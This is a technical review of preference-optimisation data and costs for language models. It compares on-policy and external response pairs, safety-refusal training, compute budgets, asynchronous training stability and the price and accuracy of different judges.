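Training a model on its own responses can help on some tasks and hurt on others, which an average score can hide. When Li and Khashabi trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on its own responses instead of UltraFeedback's, its AlpacaEval win rate was 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on coding, but 2.9 points lower on creative writing and 3.3 points lower on personal recommendations. Differences in response length didn't explain this pattern. One plausible reason is that comparing a model's own solutions targets the mistakes it makes, while open-ended writing benefits from approaches it wouldn't have tried. The two smaller differences could be noise, because each category includes only some of the benchmark's 805 prompts.

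Across the whole benchmark, the two sources were almost equal, and an equal mixture beat both with the same number of pairs:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (%) | Tulu 3 8B SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.4 | 8.5 |
| External | 27.9 | 14.2 |
| Own | 27.3 | 15.2 |
| Half of each | 29.4 | 20.6 |

The mixture also beat HyPO, which uses new responses only to restrain the policy. But all these pairs were offline, so the results don't show how external data compares with online training.

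Making the model's own responses more varied did not work as well as adding external ones. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate slightly, from 26.9% to 26.2%, and prompting the model for deliberately different answers lowered it to 21.4%. The reward model scored these responses lower, so the extra variety reduced quality. Results improved further when only the 40% of UltraFeedback pairs with the highest total reward were kept and mixed with an equal number of the model's own.

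*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of combining a model's own responses with other models' responses in preference pairs. The model was Tulu 3 8B SFT, and each prompt had four of its own responses and four from other models. A larger language model scored every response from 0 to 9, and each method used the same number of pairs with the same spread of score gaps. Pairing one of the model's own responses with one from another model worked best. Across six benchmarks, the model's average score was 1.4 points higher with these mixed pairs than with pairs of only other models' responses, and 2.6 points higher than with pairs of only its own.

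An even mix of the model's own responses and other models' responses isn't always best. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, added small amounts of the model's own responses to external data. When the chosen responses were good, adding 10% raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% did no better. When the chosen responses were poor, adding 10% raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

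### The quality of the chosen response

Pan and colleagues' main finding is that the quality of the chosen response matters much more than that of the rejected one. They sorted the responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five levels by reward model score. When the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response from the second-lowest level to the highest raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% regardless of which level the rejected response came from.

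External data therefore has an advantage when the policy is weak, because the policy's best sample may still be poor. This may also explain why a strong model gains little from an old public dataset, whose chosen responses may be no better than the model's own. He and colleagues found a similar effect. When the spread of score gaps was the same, training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave an average 9.4 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less.

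### When the author gives away the label

The simplest way to use a stronger model is to mark its responses as chosen and the policy's own as rejected, without asking a judge. A result from Pan and colleagues helps to show the danger. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

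Suppose one model writes both responses in every pair, with distribution $\mu$, and a given response wins a share $w$ of its comparisons. Then $\pi_c = 2\mu w$ and $\pi_r = 2\mu(1-w)$, so $\mu$ cancels and the ratio $\pi_c/\pi_r = w/(1-w)$ reflects only the judge's preference. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the ratio instead reflects all the differences between the two models, including those that don't affect any judge's preference.

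For example, suppose the two models that wrote the responses differ only in how often they end with an offer of further help. The first does so in 40% of its responses and the second in 20%. The ratio is then 2 for responses with the offer and 0.75 for those without. When β is 0.1, both ratios are raised to the tenth power, so the best-fitting policy's odds of making the offer are about 18,000 times the reference model's. Real training stops far short of this, but it moves the policy in that direction.

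He and colleagues tested the effect using equal numbers of the model's own responses and external responses in every condition. The average score on three benchmarks was 29.4 when either kind could be the chosen response, 23.4 when the model's own responses were always chosen, and 15.9 when the external responses were always chosen. The starting model averaged 16.9, so always choosing the external responses was slightly worse than no preference training.

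Pan and colleagues seem to contradict this. They started from the same model and also paired external chosen responses with the model's own rejected ones, but the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 12.7% to 37.6%. The difference may be freshness, because in their runs the current policy kept writing new rejected responses. Near the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta(x,y_c) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta(x,y_r)$$

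Here $\ell_\theta$ is again the log-ratio, and only the policy's own probability affects its gradient because the reference model is fixed. If $y_r$ comes from the current policy, the second term averages to zero because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. Training then amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, with a small KL penalty from the next term in the expansion. Supervised fine-tuning alone did nearly as well, reaching 35.8%. If the rejected responses are fixed, the second term no longer averages to zero once the policy has changed, and training keeps making the model's original way of writing less likely. The two studies also used different data and benchmarks, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

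Labelling by author doesn't always fail: Olmo 3's developers used it, but with pairs in which the policy wrote neither response.

### Safety training

Whether the responses come from the model itself or from other models seems to matter most when the aim is to make a model refuse harmful requests. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety pairs each. It gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the response the highest harmfulness rating. The table shows average results across the six models.

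| Chosen response | Rejected response | Attack success, average (%) | Range across models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response from the dataset | Model's own | 57 | 31–69 |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 54 | 30–66 |
| Larger open model's | Model's own | 55 | 33–69 |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 28 | 3–45 |
| Original dataset pairs, with human labels | Same dataset | 26 | 4–41 |
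| Best from all 11 models | Worst from the same 11 | 22 | 4–39 |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14 | 1–29 |

The model's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models. But the largest differences are between the top three rows and the rest, and in those three rows the label can be predicted from which model wrote the response. When a reward model chose from responses by 11 models, the disadvantage relative to the model's own responses shrank to eight points. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from labelling responses by which model wrote them, and less from using other models' responses.

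The training curves fit this reading. With GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues tried to remove the cues that reveal a response's source from the pairs that used human-preferred responses. The attack success rate was 51% before any changes, 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed formatting marks and 53% after they matched relevance. None of these changes lowered the rate much, so the cues are evidently subtler than length, formatting or relevance.

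The study's results have two weak points. On a simpler measure that looks for refusal phrases, the pool of 11 models was safer than the model's own responses, with an average attack success rate of 36% against 54%. The study also found that who wrote the responses had almost no effect on general ability, but it measured this mostly with multiple-choice benchmarks, which are unlikely to detect changes in open-ended writing.

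The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) also supports training on the model's own responses. It compares human-written refusals with refusals the model wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse. The human-written ones had high perplexity under the model, and training on them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. The developers adopted the self-written refusals, which avoided both problems. The report gives no figures for this comparison.

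### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what "on-policy" means. Li and Khashabi sampled once from the starting model, as did He and colleagues, while Sun and colleagues sampled again before the second round. Only resampling lets the model's own responses improve along with the policy. Neither one-off comparison captures the large gains that Lanchantin and colleagues measured from frequent refreshes, so an equal mixture of the model's own and other models' responses may lose its advantage over training that resamples regularly.

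The strength of the starting model explains some of the remaining differences between studies. In He and colleagues' study, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had no earlier preference training, did slightly better with other models' responses. In Sun and colleagues' study, Llama 3 8B Instruct did much better with its own. But Li and Khashabi found no overall difference on the same kind of data for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is also a strong starting model. Li and Khashabi used a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, while Sun and colleagues used PairRM, and the training settings also differed. No study has varied the judge and the starting model together, so it's unclear which of these matters.

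*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) offers more evidence that the effect of preference pairs depends on the model's starting point. It applied DPO to pairs in which people had written both responses. When training started from unchanged models, their outputs moved closer to human writing in three of four settings. When it started from models already fine-tuned on human responses, the same pairs moved the outputs further away in all four. Similarity to human writing isn't the same as quality, however.

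Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, give weak evidence for their conclusion that who writes the data matters more than its quality. They trained EuroLLM 9B in seven languages. With joint training in all the languages, the average gain on structured tasks was 0.4 points from the model's own responses and 0.2 points from those of a smaller model, aya-3B. The difference is tiny, and aya-3B is also a weaker model, so the experiment can't separate authorship from quality.

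### A procedure for deciding

The evidence doesn't support one default for every model, but a developer can settle the question fairly cheaply:

1. **Relabel the external data.** Use the judge that will label the model's own responses. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, found that an independent reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels in four popular open datasets. Without relabelling, a comparison of authors is also a comparison of judges.
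2. **Run the boundary test separately for each kind of task.** Treat scores between about 0.4 and 0.6 as undecided. With 2,000 prompts, chance moves the score by only a point or two, but a different judge can move it much further, as happened with Zephyr. If possible, repeat part of the test with a second judge.
3. **Check whether the author predicts the label.** In mixed pairs, each source should supply chosen and rejected responses about equally often. A simple classifier that separates chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly is a warning, although no separation at all would mean that the labels carry little information.
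4. **Train three small pilots from the same starting model.** Use the model's own pairs, external pairs and an equal mixture, with the same prompts, number of pairs and settings. About 10,000 pairs each should be enough to reveal large effects, since Wang and colleagues used that many. Repeat each pilot with another random seed if the budget allows.
5. **Evaluate the pilots with a judge that took no part in training.** Report each task separately, along with response length, success rates for harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. On 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points, so a gap of two or three points between pilots isn't a reason to prefer either.
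6. **Choose by task.** Where the model's own responses win clearly, a generation loop is worth considering. If the results are close, a mixture with the best-scoring external responses is a reasonable choice, and external data alone is cheaper. For refusals, start with pairs in which the model wrote both responses, and use a system prompt to obtain safe answers if it rarely gives them. If no pilot improves on the starting model, as nearly happened with Phi-2, more supervised fine-tuning may be a better use of the budget.
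7. **Repeat the boundary test after the first full round.** Zephyr needed external data at 8.1% and its own responses at 20.8%, and a developer who kept the first choice would have stopped at 23.8% instead of 33.3%.

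## What each regime costs in compute

A developer who trains on a public preference dataset needs compute only for the training. Generating new pairs takes additional compute to write the responses and judge them. Counting arithmetic operations gives a rough estimate of the compute each step needs, but the time a step takes can be very different from what one would expect from the count.

### Counting operations

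A language model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to read or write a token, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N operations per token, because the backward pass that calculates the gradients adds about 4N. DPO also needs the reference model's probability for every response, which adds another 2N and brings the total to about 8N. If the reference model stays fixed, the developer can store these probabilities and skip that computation on later passes through the data.

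Suppose a policy with 8 billion parameters generates four 500-token responses to each of 60,000 prompts. A judge scores all 240,000 responses, and the best and worst responses to each prompt form a pair. The policy generates 120 million tokens, which takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. The pairs contain 60 million of those tokens, and one pass of DPO over them takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The compute used for judging varies far more. A reward model with 0.4 billion parameters takes about 10¹⁷ operations to score everything, while one with 8 billion takes 1.9 × 10¹⁸, as much as generating the responses. A judge with 32 billion parameters that reads each response and then writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning about it takes 2.3 × 10¹⁹. The table gives the totals in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

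| Source of the 60,000 pairs | Generation | Judging | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset with its own labels | 0 | 0 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Existing dataset relabelled by an 8B reward model | 0 | 0.96 | 3.84 | 4.80 |
| New responses, 0.4B reward model | 1.92 | 0.10 | 3.84 | 5.86 |
| New responses, 8B reward model | 1.92 | 1.92 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| New responses, 32B judge that writes out its reasoning | 1.92 | 23.04 | 3.84 | 28.80 |

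With a reward model as the judge, a round of training on new responses takes 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as training on an existing dataset. With the large judge, it takes 7.5 times as much, and judging accounts for 80% of the total.

These figures leave out the prompts. If each prompt has 200 tokens, generation takes only about 10% more compute, because the policy can process a prompt once and reuse the result for all four responses. Training and reward-model scoring take about 40% more, because the models usually process the prompt again with each response. Prompts that yield no pair also use compute. They made up about half of each batch in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, which doubles the compute needed to generate and judge responses for each usable pair.

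Online training takes about as many operations as offline training on the same number of self-generated pairs, because copying the new weights to the generator involves almost no arithmetic. Offline training saves compute only if the developer reuses pairs or uses pairs that somebody else produced.

The training method also affects how much compute is needed. GRPO trains on all four responses instead of two, which would double the training compute in this example to about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ if it also uses a reference model. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured a similar difference in *Asynchronous RLHF* when they trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, sampling four answers per problem. Online DPO, which trained on the best and worst answers, took 218 minutes, while RLOO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO that trained on all four, took 385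 minutes. In a separate experiment on general instructions, PPO took more than twice as long as online DPO, partly because it also trains a value network.

### Why generation can take most of the time

In the worked example, generation needs half as many operations as training, but it can take longer. A model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel, including during training, but it generates new tokens one at a time. For each new token, the chip reads all of the model's parameters from memory. An 8B model takes 16 GB at the usual 16 bits per parameter. Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre chip, needs about 8 milliseconds to read that much and only about 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. A chip generating one response at a time therefore uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

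Generating many responses at once helps because each read of the parameters serves all of them. On an A100, about 150 simultaneous responses would in principle make computation take as long as reading the parameters. But the chip also has to store and read separate attention data for each response, which limits how many it can handle at once.

Differences in response length waste more time. Suppose a batch contains 256 responses that average 500 tokens, and the longest has 2,000. The chip needs 2,000 steps to finish the batch, and on average only 64 responses are still being generated at each step. If training needs the complete batch, it must also wait for the longest response. The problem is worse for reasoning models and agents, whose responses vary greatly in length.

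Software also makes a large difference to generation time. Noukhovitch and colleagues needed about 60 seconds on four A100s to generate 1,024 mathematics answers with a standard training library. With vLLM, a library designed for generation, they needed about 11.5 seconds on one A100, about a twentieth of the GPU time.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a breakdown of measured times. In its method, DMAPO, Mistral 7B writes four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of Qwen3 8B rate each response for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and a fourth checks for errors in reasoning. DMAPO keeps a response only if its ratings are close to each other and either all high or all low, which leaves 1,871 of 54,236 responses. The policy then trains on these with KTO, a loss that uses single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs.

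Generation took 6.4 hours of A100 time, scoring took 6.8 and training took 0.6. If the responses average about 250 tokens, close to the model's average on a standard test set, generating them takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. An A100 at full capacity could do that in about ten minutes, so generation ran at less than 3% of capacity. By the same estimate, ordinary DPO on 10,000 existing pairs, which took 2.0 hours, ran at about 10%.

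Scoring took only slightly longer than generating the responses, even though having four 8B models read every response takes more than four times as many operations as writing them. Judges that mostly read are fast for their size because they process the tokens in parallel. A judge that writes long explanations loses this advantage, so it may take even longer than the worked example suggests.

### What existing data saves

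DMAPO used 13.8 GPU-hours in total, about seven times as much as DPO on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The comparison excludes the resources that UltraFeedback's developers had already used to create the dataset. It is also less clear for the methods in the study that generate responses during training. Yao and colleagues list all 12.0 hours for SPPO, an iterative method, under training, although SPPO also has to generate and compare new responses.

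The extra compute produced a better model than the starting one in one of two cases. On MT-Bench, Mistral 7B scored 7.41 before preference training, 7.08 after DPO and 7.50 after DMAPO. Training it on 1,871 randomly chosen responses from the same pool gave 7.10, so the selection mattered more than the use of the model's own responses. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 7.85 before training, 7.55 after DPO and 7.80 after DMAPO, so the main benefit of DMAPO for this model was avoiding most of the drop seen with DPO.

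A developer can spread the compute used to make a dataset over several runs. DMAPO's data took 13.2 hours to make, and each further run on it takes 0.6 hours, compared with 2.0 for DPO on the larger dataset. DMAPO therefore uses less total compute from the tenth run onward. A team that compares losses, settings and random seeds could plausibly do ten runs, and Yao and colleagues did reuse the data with three other losses. However, they had to generate and score a new set for Llama because the method depends on the policy's own responses.

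Reusing recorded data saves more compute when generating new data involves acting in an environment, such as calling tools or talking to a simulated customer. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) trains agents on recorded sequences of expert actions. At each recorded step, the current policy proposes four next actions. The method marks the expert's action as chosen and the most probable wrong proposal as rejected. It never carries out the proposed actions, which saves the compute of running whole tasks.

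On a customer service benchmark, one training step of Agentic-DPO on a 9B model took 1.6 times as long as a step of supervised fine-tuning, while a step of GRPO took 13.6 times as long. Success rates were 41.4% for Agentic-DPO, 40.0% for GRPO and 21.7% for supervised fine-tuning. Chen and Yuille attribute the factor of 1.6 to processing both the expert's action and the rejected one, so it may not include the time spent sampling the policy's proposed actions. They call the method offline, but the policy generates new rejected actions in each of five rounds, which makes it closer to iterative training with chosen actions from an expert. The policy gets no training on situations that the expert never encountered.

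In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that research questions on the web, where each search also costs money. They ran 50 steps of GRPO on an 8B model, with 128 questions per step and eight attempts at each. The searches cost about $350. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs, or roughly 1,100 to 1,600 GPU-hours for the whole run. Even at one dollar per GPU-hour, the hardware would have cost at least three times as much as the searches.

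Zhou and colleagues' alternative, OffSeeker, uses supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 recorded research sessions, followed by DPO on 21,000 pairs. Training makes no searches, so they put its search cost at zero, but this excludes the live web searches agents made to produce the sessions. Questions in the dataset took an average of 11.2 tool calls. If most of those calls were searches, at a tenth of a cent each, the 33,000 sessions would have cost about as much as the GRPO run. Other developers can reuse the published sessions without paying for the searches again.

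OffSeeker also performed about as well as WebExplorer 8B, a similar model trained with online reinforcement learning. It scored higher on three of six benchmarks and lower on the other three. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of difficult web research in Chinese, OffSeeker scored 26.6% and WebExplorer 31.8%. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the searches used to train WebExplorer cost more than $2,918. The two models learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't show what online training would have added to OffSeeker.

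### Comparisons at equal labelling budgets

If judgements are the scarce resource, a fair comparison gives online and offline training the same number of them. In an example from outside language modelling, *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026) used DPO to improve Boltz-2, a model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The judge was a formula that scores how closely a prediction matches the known structure, from 0 to 1. In a real application, the judge could be a simulation that takes days or a laboratory test.

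The offline version used all its judgements on structures from the starting model and trained on them until it stopped improving. The online version split the same number of judgements over several rounds and sampled from the updated model in each. With 100 judgements, the two versions differed very little. With 1,000, the online version reached an average score of 0.71, while the offline version stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many judgements it used.

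The offline version also took longer. With 1,000 judgements, an online run took about an hour and a half on one GPU, while an offline run took about 22 hours because it made so many passes over the same data. Sampling fewer structures during training doesn't reduce the total time if extra passes use up the time saved.

The result may not carry over to language models. The main comparison covers one protein, with three to five runs per setting, and the online version also reset its reference model every round, which weakened the KL penalty. With up to 100 judgements, sampling many structures and keeping the best tenth worked better than DPO. With fewer than 1,000, a search method that leaves the model unchanged worked best.

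Noukhovitch and colleagues ran a similar test on language models that summarised Reddit posts. Every run used about 130,000 samples and 256 updates, but the interval between generating new samples ranged from 1 to 64 updates. The runs therefore needed almost the same number of operations and differed mainly in how old their samples were. PPO did best with new samples at every update, almost as well with new samples every 2 updates, and steadily worse at longer intervals. Older samples slowed its progress, but its win rate at a given distance from the starting model was about the same for all intervals.

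### Overlapping generation and training

Generating new samples at every update keeps the data current, but it can leave expensive hardware idle. In synchronous training, the generator and the trainer take turns, so each sits idle while the other runs. Asynchronous training runs both at once on separate GPUs. While the trainer trains on one batch, the generator produces the next with slightly older weights.

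If writing a batch takes $g$ seconds and training on it takes $t$, the time per step is

$$T_{\text{sync}} = g + t, \qquad T_{\text{async}} \approx \max(g, t)$$

This saves the most when the two times are equal, in which case it halves the elapsed time. It doesn't reduce the number of operations.

Noukhovitch and colleagues compared synchronous and asynchronous online DPO by training Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions. One of eight GPUs generated responses and the other seven trained the policy. The synchronous run alternated between generation, which took 21 seconds per step, and training, which took 33, so about 42% of the GPU time went unused. The asynchronous run did both at once, training on samples that were one update old. Ideally each step would have taken 33 seconds, but the two processes slowed each other down and training took 39.

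Models trained synchronously and asynchronously both won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written responses, with GPT-4o as the judge. The size of the time saving is less certain, because the main results show a fall from 230 minutes to 142, or 38%, while an appendix table shows a fall from 213 to 154, or 28%. On the mathematics problems, asynchronous training cut the time from 218 minutes to 129, or 41%. The paper calls this 68% faster because it compares speeds there instead of times. Accuracy on these problems was 52.2% with synchronous training and 52.6% with asynchronous.

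Asynchronous training still wastes time if generation and training run at very different speeds. In the summarisation runs with a 2.8B policy, the generator sat idle for half of each step. Noukhovitch and colleagues used that time to generate four responses per prompt instead of two and trained on the best and worst. This widened the reward gap within each pair, which let them halve the number of updates. Training became 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous version at the same win rate, but the policy ended up further from the starting model. When generation was slower than training, they tried several updates on each batch. The smaller models learned more from each sample this way, but their KL divergence from the starting model also increased.

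Online DPO was the least affected by old samples in these tests. It was the only method that still learned reasonably well with a refresh interval of 64, while PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance as the interval grew. Old samples also did less harm to larger policies. A 410M policy fell well short of its best results at intervals of 16 and 32, but a 2.8B policy stayed close to its best even at 64. Using a larger reward model didn't help.

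Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that online DPO's tolerance of old samples may come from its contrastive loss, because a method that only imitated the better of two responses did much worse with them. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, imitation worked well on shuffled pairs, which seems to contradict this. The results may differ because the samples were out of date in different ways. Tang and colleagues' shuffled pool included responses from later, better policies, which are useful to imitate from the start. With a long refresh interval, all the old samples come from earlier and usually worse policies, so imitating them holds the policy back.

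### How old the samples can be

Reinforcement learning with old samples can fail suddenly after improving for a long time. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, studied when this happens. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using only GRPO's usual clipping to correct for old samples. They varied the refresh interval and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and counted a run as collapsed if its reward dropped abruptly and severely. The table shows the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

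| Refresh interval | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 updates | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate. Runs were stable when this product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. This is because stability depends on how far the policy has moved since the generator last received its weights, which depends on both the number of updates and their size. Doubling the refresh interval therefore means roughly halving the learning rate.

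Among the runs that collapsed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate. The number of updates before collapse multiplied by the learning rate was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Song and colleagues explain this with a model in which old samples keep pushing the policy in one direction until its updates are no longer reliable. Lowering the learning rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it. With an interval of 32 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the reward rose at first, but the run failed after 320 updates. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, a run was still stable after about 1,400 updates.

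The agreement is less exact than it looks, because the method detects a collapse only when the generator receives new weights. With an interval of 32, the recorded times can only be multiples of 32. Most settings also had only one run, although three runs of the 3B model at the longest interval gave the same times. Qwen3 8B, tested only at an interval of 16, followed the same pattern but took twice as long to collapse. The similarity between successive gradients rose before some collapses, but near the limit it rose too late to give much warning.

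A correction can extend the limit considerably. In runs that reweight old samples by importance sampling, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace collapse to a few responses with very large weights. They measure the problem with the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one has a weight of 10 and the others a weight of 1, it falls to 1.6, so the update depends mostly on one response. In a run with Qwen2.5 7B and samples up to 10 updates old, the effective sample size collapsed even with capped weights, and then the KL divergence jumped and accuracy dropped sharply.

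Huang and colleagues' method, VCPO, scales the learning rate with the square root of the effective sample size. If the effective sample size falls to a quarter of its value with new samples, the learning rate halves. Methods such as GRPO subtract the average reward from each response's reward, but VCPO subtracts a weighted average, in which responses with large importance weights and large gradients count more because they add most of the noise.

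With these changes, training remained stable with samples up to 128 updates old, on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In a long mathematics task with tool use, VCPO matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105, with samples at most two updates old. This is more than the twofold speedup that simple overlap allows, likely because the generator keeps generating while it receives new weights, so it doesn't have to wait for the longest response in each batch.

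In the same task, a run with capped weights collapsed even though its samples were at most two updates old. Importance weights become more extreme as responses get longer, so a limit that works for short summaries may be far too loose for an agent that writes thousands of tokens.

None of this work on collapse tested DPO. The DPO loss has no importance weights, so a few large weights can't dominate its updates, but training can still become unstable when samples are too old. For example, Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following runs were unstable with a refresh interval of 100. For asynchronous online DPO, the best-supported choice is to use samples that are one update old, which matched synchronous training in both of Noukhovitch and colleagues' larger tests. A developer who wants a longer delay should also lower the learning rate and test the setting for the full planned run, since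 a shorter trial could end before a collapse.

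## Choosing a cheaper judge

In the earlier worked example, judging took between 2% and 80% of the total compute cost, depending on the judge. The options below run roughly from the most expensive to the cheapest. They differ in how they turn two responses into a label and in what they require to label responses the policy has just written.

### People and prompted models

Human labels cost a dollar or more each, by Lambert's estimate. Other judges are usually measured against them, but human labels are noisy. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators only about 65% of the time.

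A developer can prompt a large language model to judge a pair of responses in two ways. One is to show it both responses and ask which is better. The model can favour a response because of its position, so a careful developer randomises the order or asks twice with the order swapped. The other is to ask the model to score each response separately, then compare the scores. This avoids position bias but produces many ties.

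Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured how much ties and random variation affect a judge's accuracy. They work at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, in which the judge must pick the best of four responses, so guessing gets 25% right. GPT-5.4 was right 71.7% of the time when it scored each response once from 1 to 10. About a fifth of the examples ended in a tie, which counted as an error. Averaging eight scores per response cut ties to 4.5% and raised accuracy to 81.5%. Adding a sentence to the prompt about what matters for the type of task, such as correct reasoning in mathematics, raised accuracy to 83.6%.

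Smaller models gained even more from averaging. GPT-5.4 nano rose from about 52% to 71.4%, which is close to the full model's result with a single score. It did so at 40% of the full model's price. Three scores per response gave most of the benefit. Sending only the uncertain cases to a larger model worked less well than averaging a small model's scores. Ties do less harm in a training loop than in this test because the developer can drop the tied pairs.

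A cheap judge can look better than it is if the test pairs are easy. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents that operate computers, found that a judge 42 times cheaper lost only about three points on the full set. On the hard examples, however, the best judge costing under $3 to run once on the full set was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, which cost about $100.

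### Judges that reason before the verdict

A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It might solve the problem itself and then check each response against its answer. At GPT-5.4's price of $15 per million output tokens, every 1,000 tokens of reasoning add 1.5 cents to the cost of a judgment.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) includes a comparison on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in which one response is correct and the other isn't.

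| Judge | Knowledge (%) | Reasoning (%) | Mathematics (%) | Coding (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 59.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 74.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 |
| Skywork reward model, 8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 |

More reasoning helped o3-mini most on logic and code, where a judge can work out the answer. It helped less on knowledge questions, probably because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. The 8B reward model writes no reasoning, yet it did better than o3-mini on knowledge and mathematics. These models are now old, so newer reasoning judges should do better. The extra compute is easiest to justify for tasks where a judge can find an error by working through the problem but a program can't check the answer.

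### Reward models and small rankers

A reward model computes its score from the vector at a response's last token, and it needs little compute because it generates no text. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reduces the compute further by placing several responses in one input and scoring each from its last token, so the model processes the prompt only once. The model processes each later response in the context of the earlier ones, so their order could affect the scores.

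The quality of the training labels can matter more than the size of the reward model. For the Skywork models, people verified a small set of pairs, and language models then labelled many more, using similar verified pairs as examples in the prompt. An 8B model trained on 290,000 curated pairs from an early version of the data beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70B parameters. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement. Developers therefore still have to pay for expensive judgements to train a cheap reward model, but they pay only once and every later user benefits.

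PairRM, the 0.4-billion-parameter judge from the Zephyr experiments, reads the prompt and both responses together in one pass and estimates which response is better. This lets it compare details directly, such as two different dates for the same event. But by default it cuts off each response after about 400 tokens, so it can't judge the end of a long answer. PairRM dates from 2023, and newer reward models of similar size are a natural alternative. Skywork's smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 67.6% on JudgeBench, ahead of GPT-4o.

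### Accuracy and price side by side

Lail and Markham's results and Skywork's both come from RewardBench 2, but Skywork's published average includes an extra category and gives every category equal weight. Leaving out that category and weighting the rest by their number of examples makes the figures roughly comparable. The prices below are estimates for one pair of responses, assuming that the judge reads 700 tokens for each response and that GPT-5.4 writes a 150-token explanation. The reward model prices also assume an A100 that costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of capacity.

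| Judge | Best of four responses picked (%) | Cost per pair (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores and a task criterion | 83.6 | 4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight scores and a task criterion | 85.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, eight scores | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| Skywork reward model, 8B (from Llama 3.1) | 89.1 | 0.01 |
| Skywork reward model, 8B (from Qwen3) | 85.0 | 0.01 |
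| Skywork reward model, 0.6B | 70.5 | under 0.001 |

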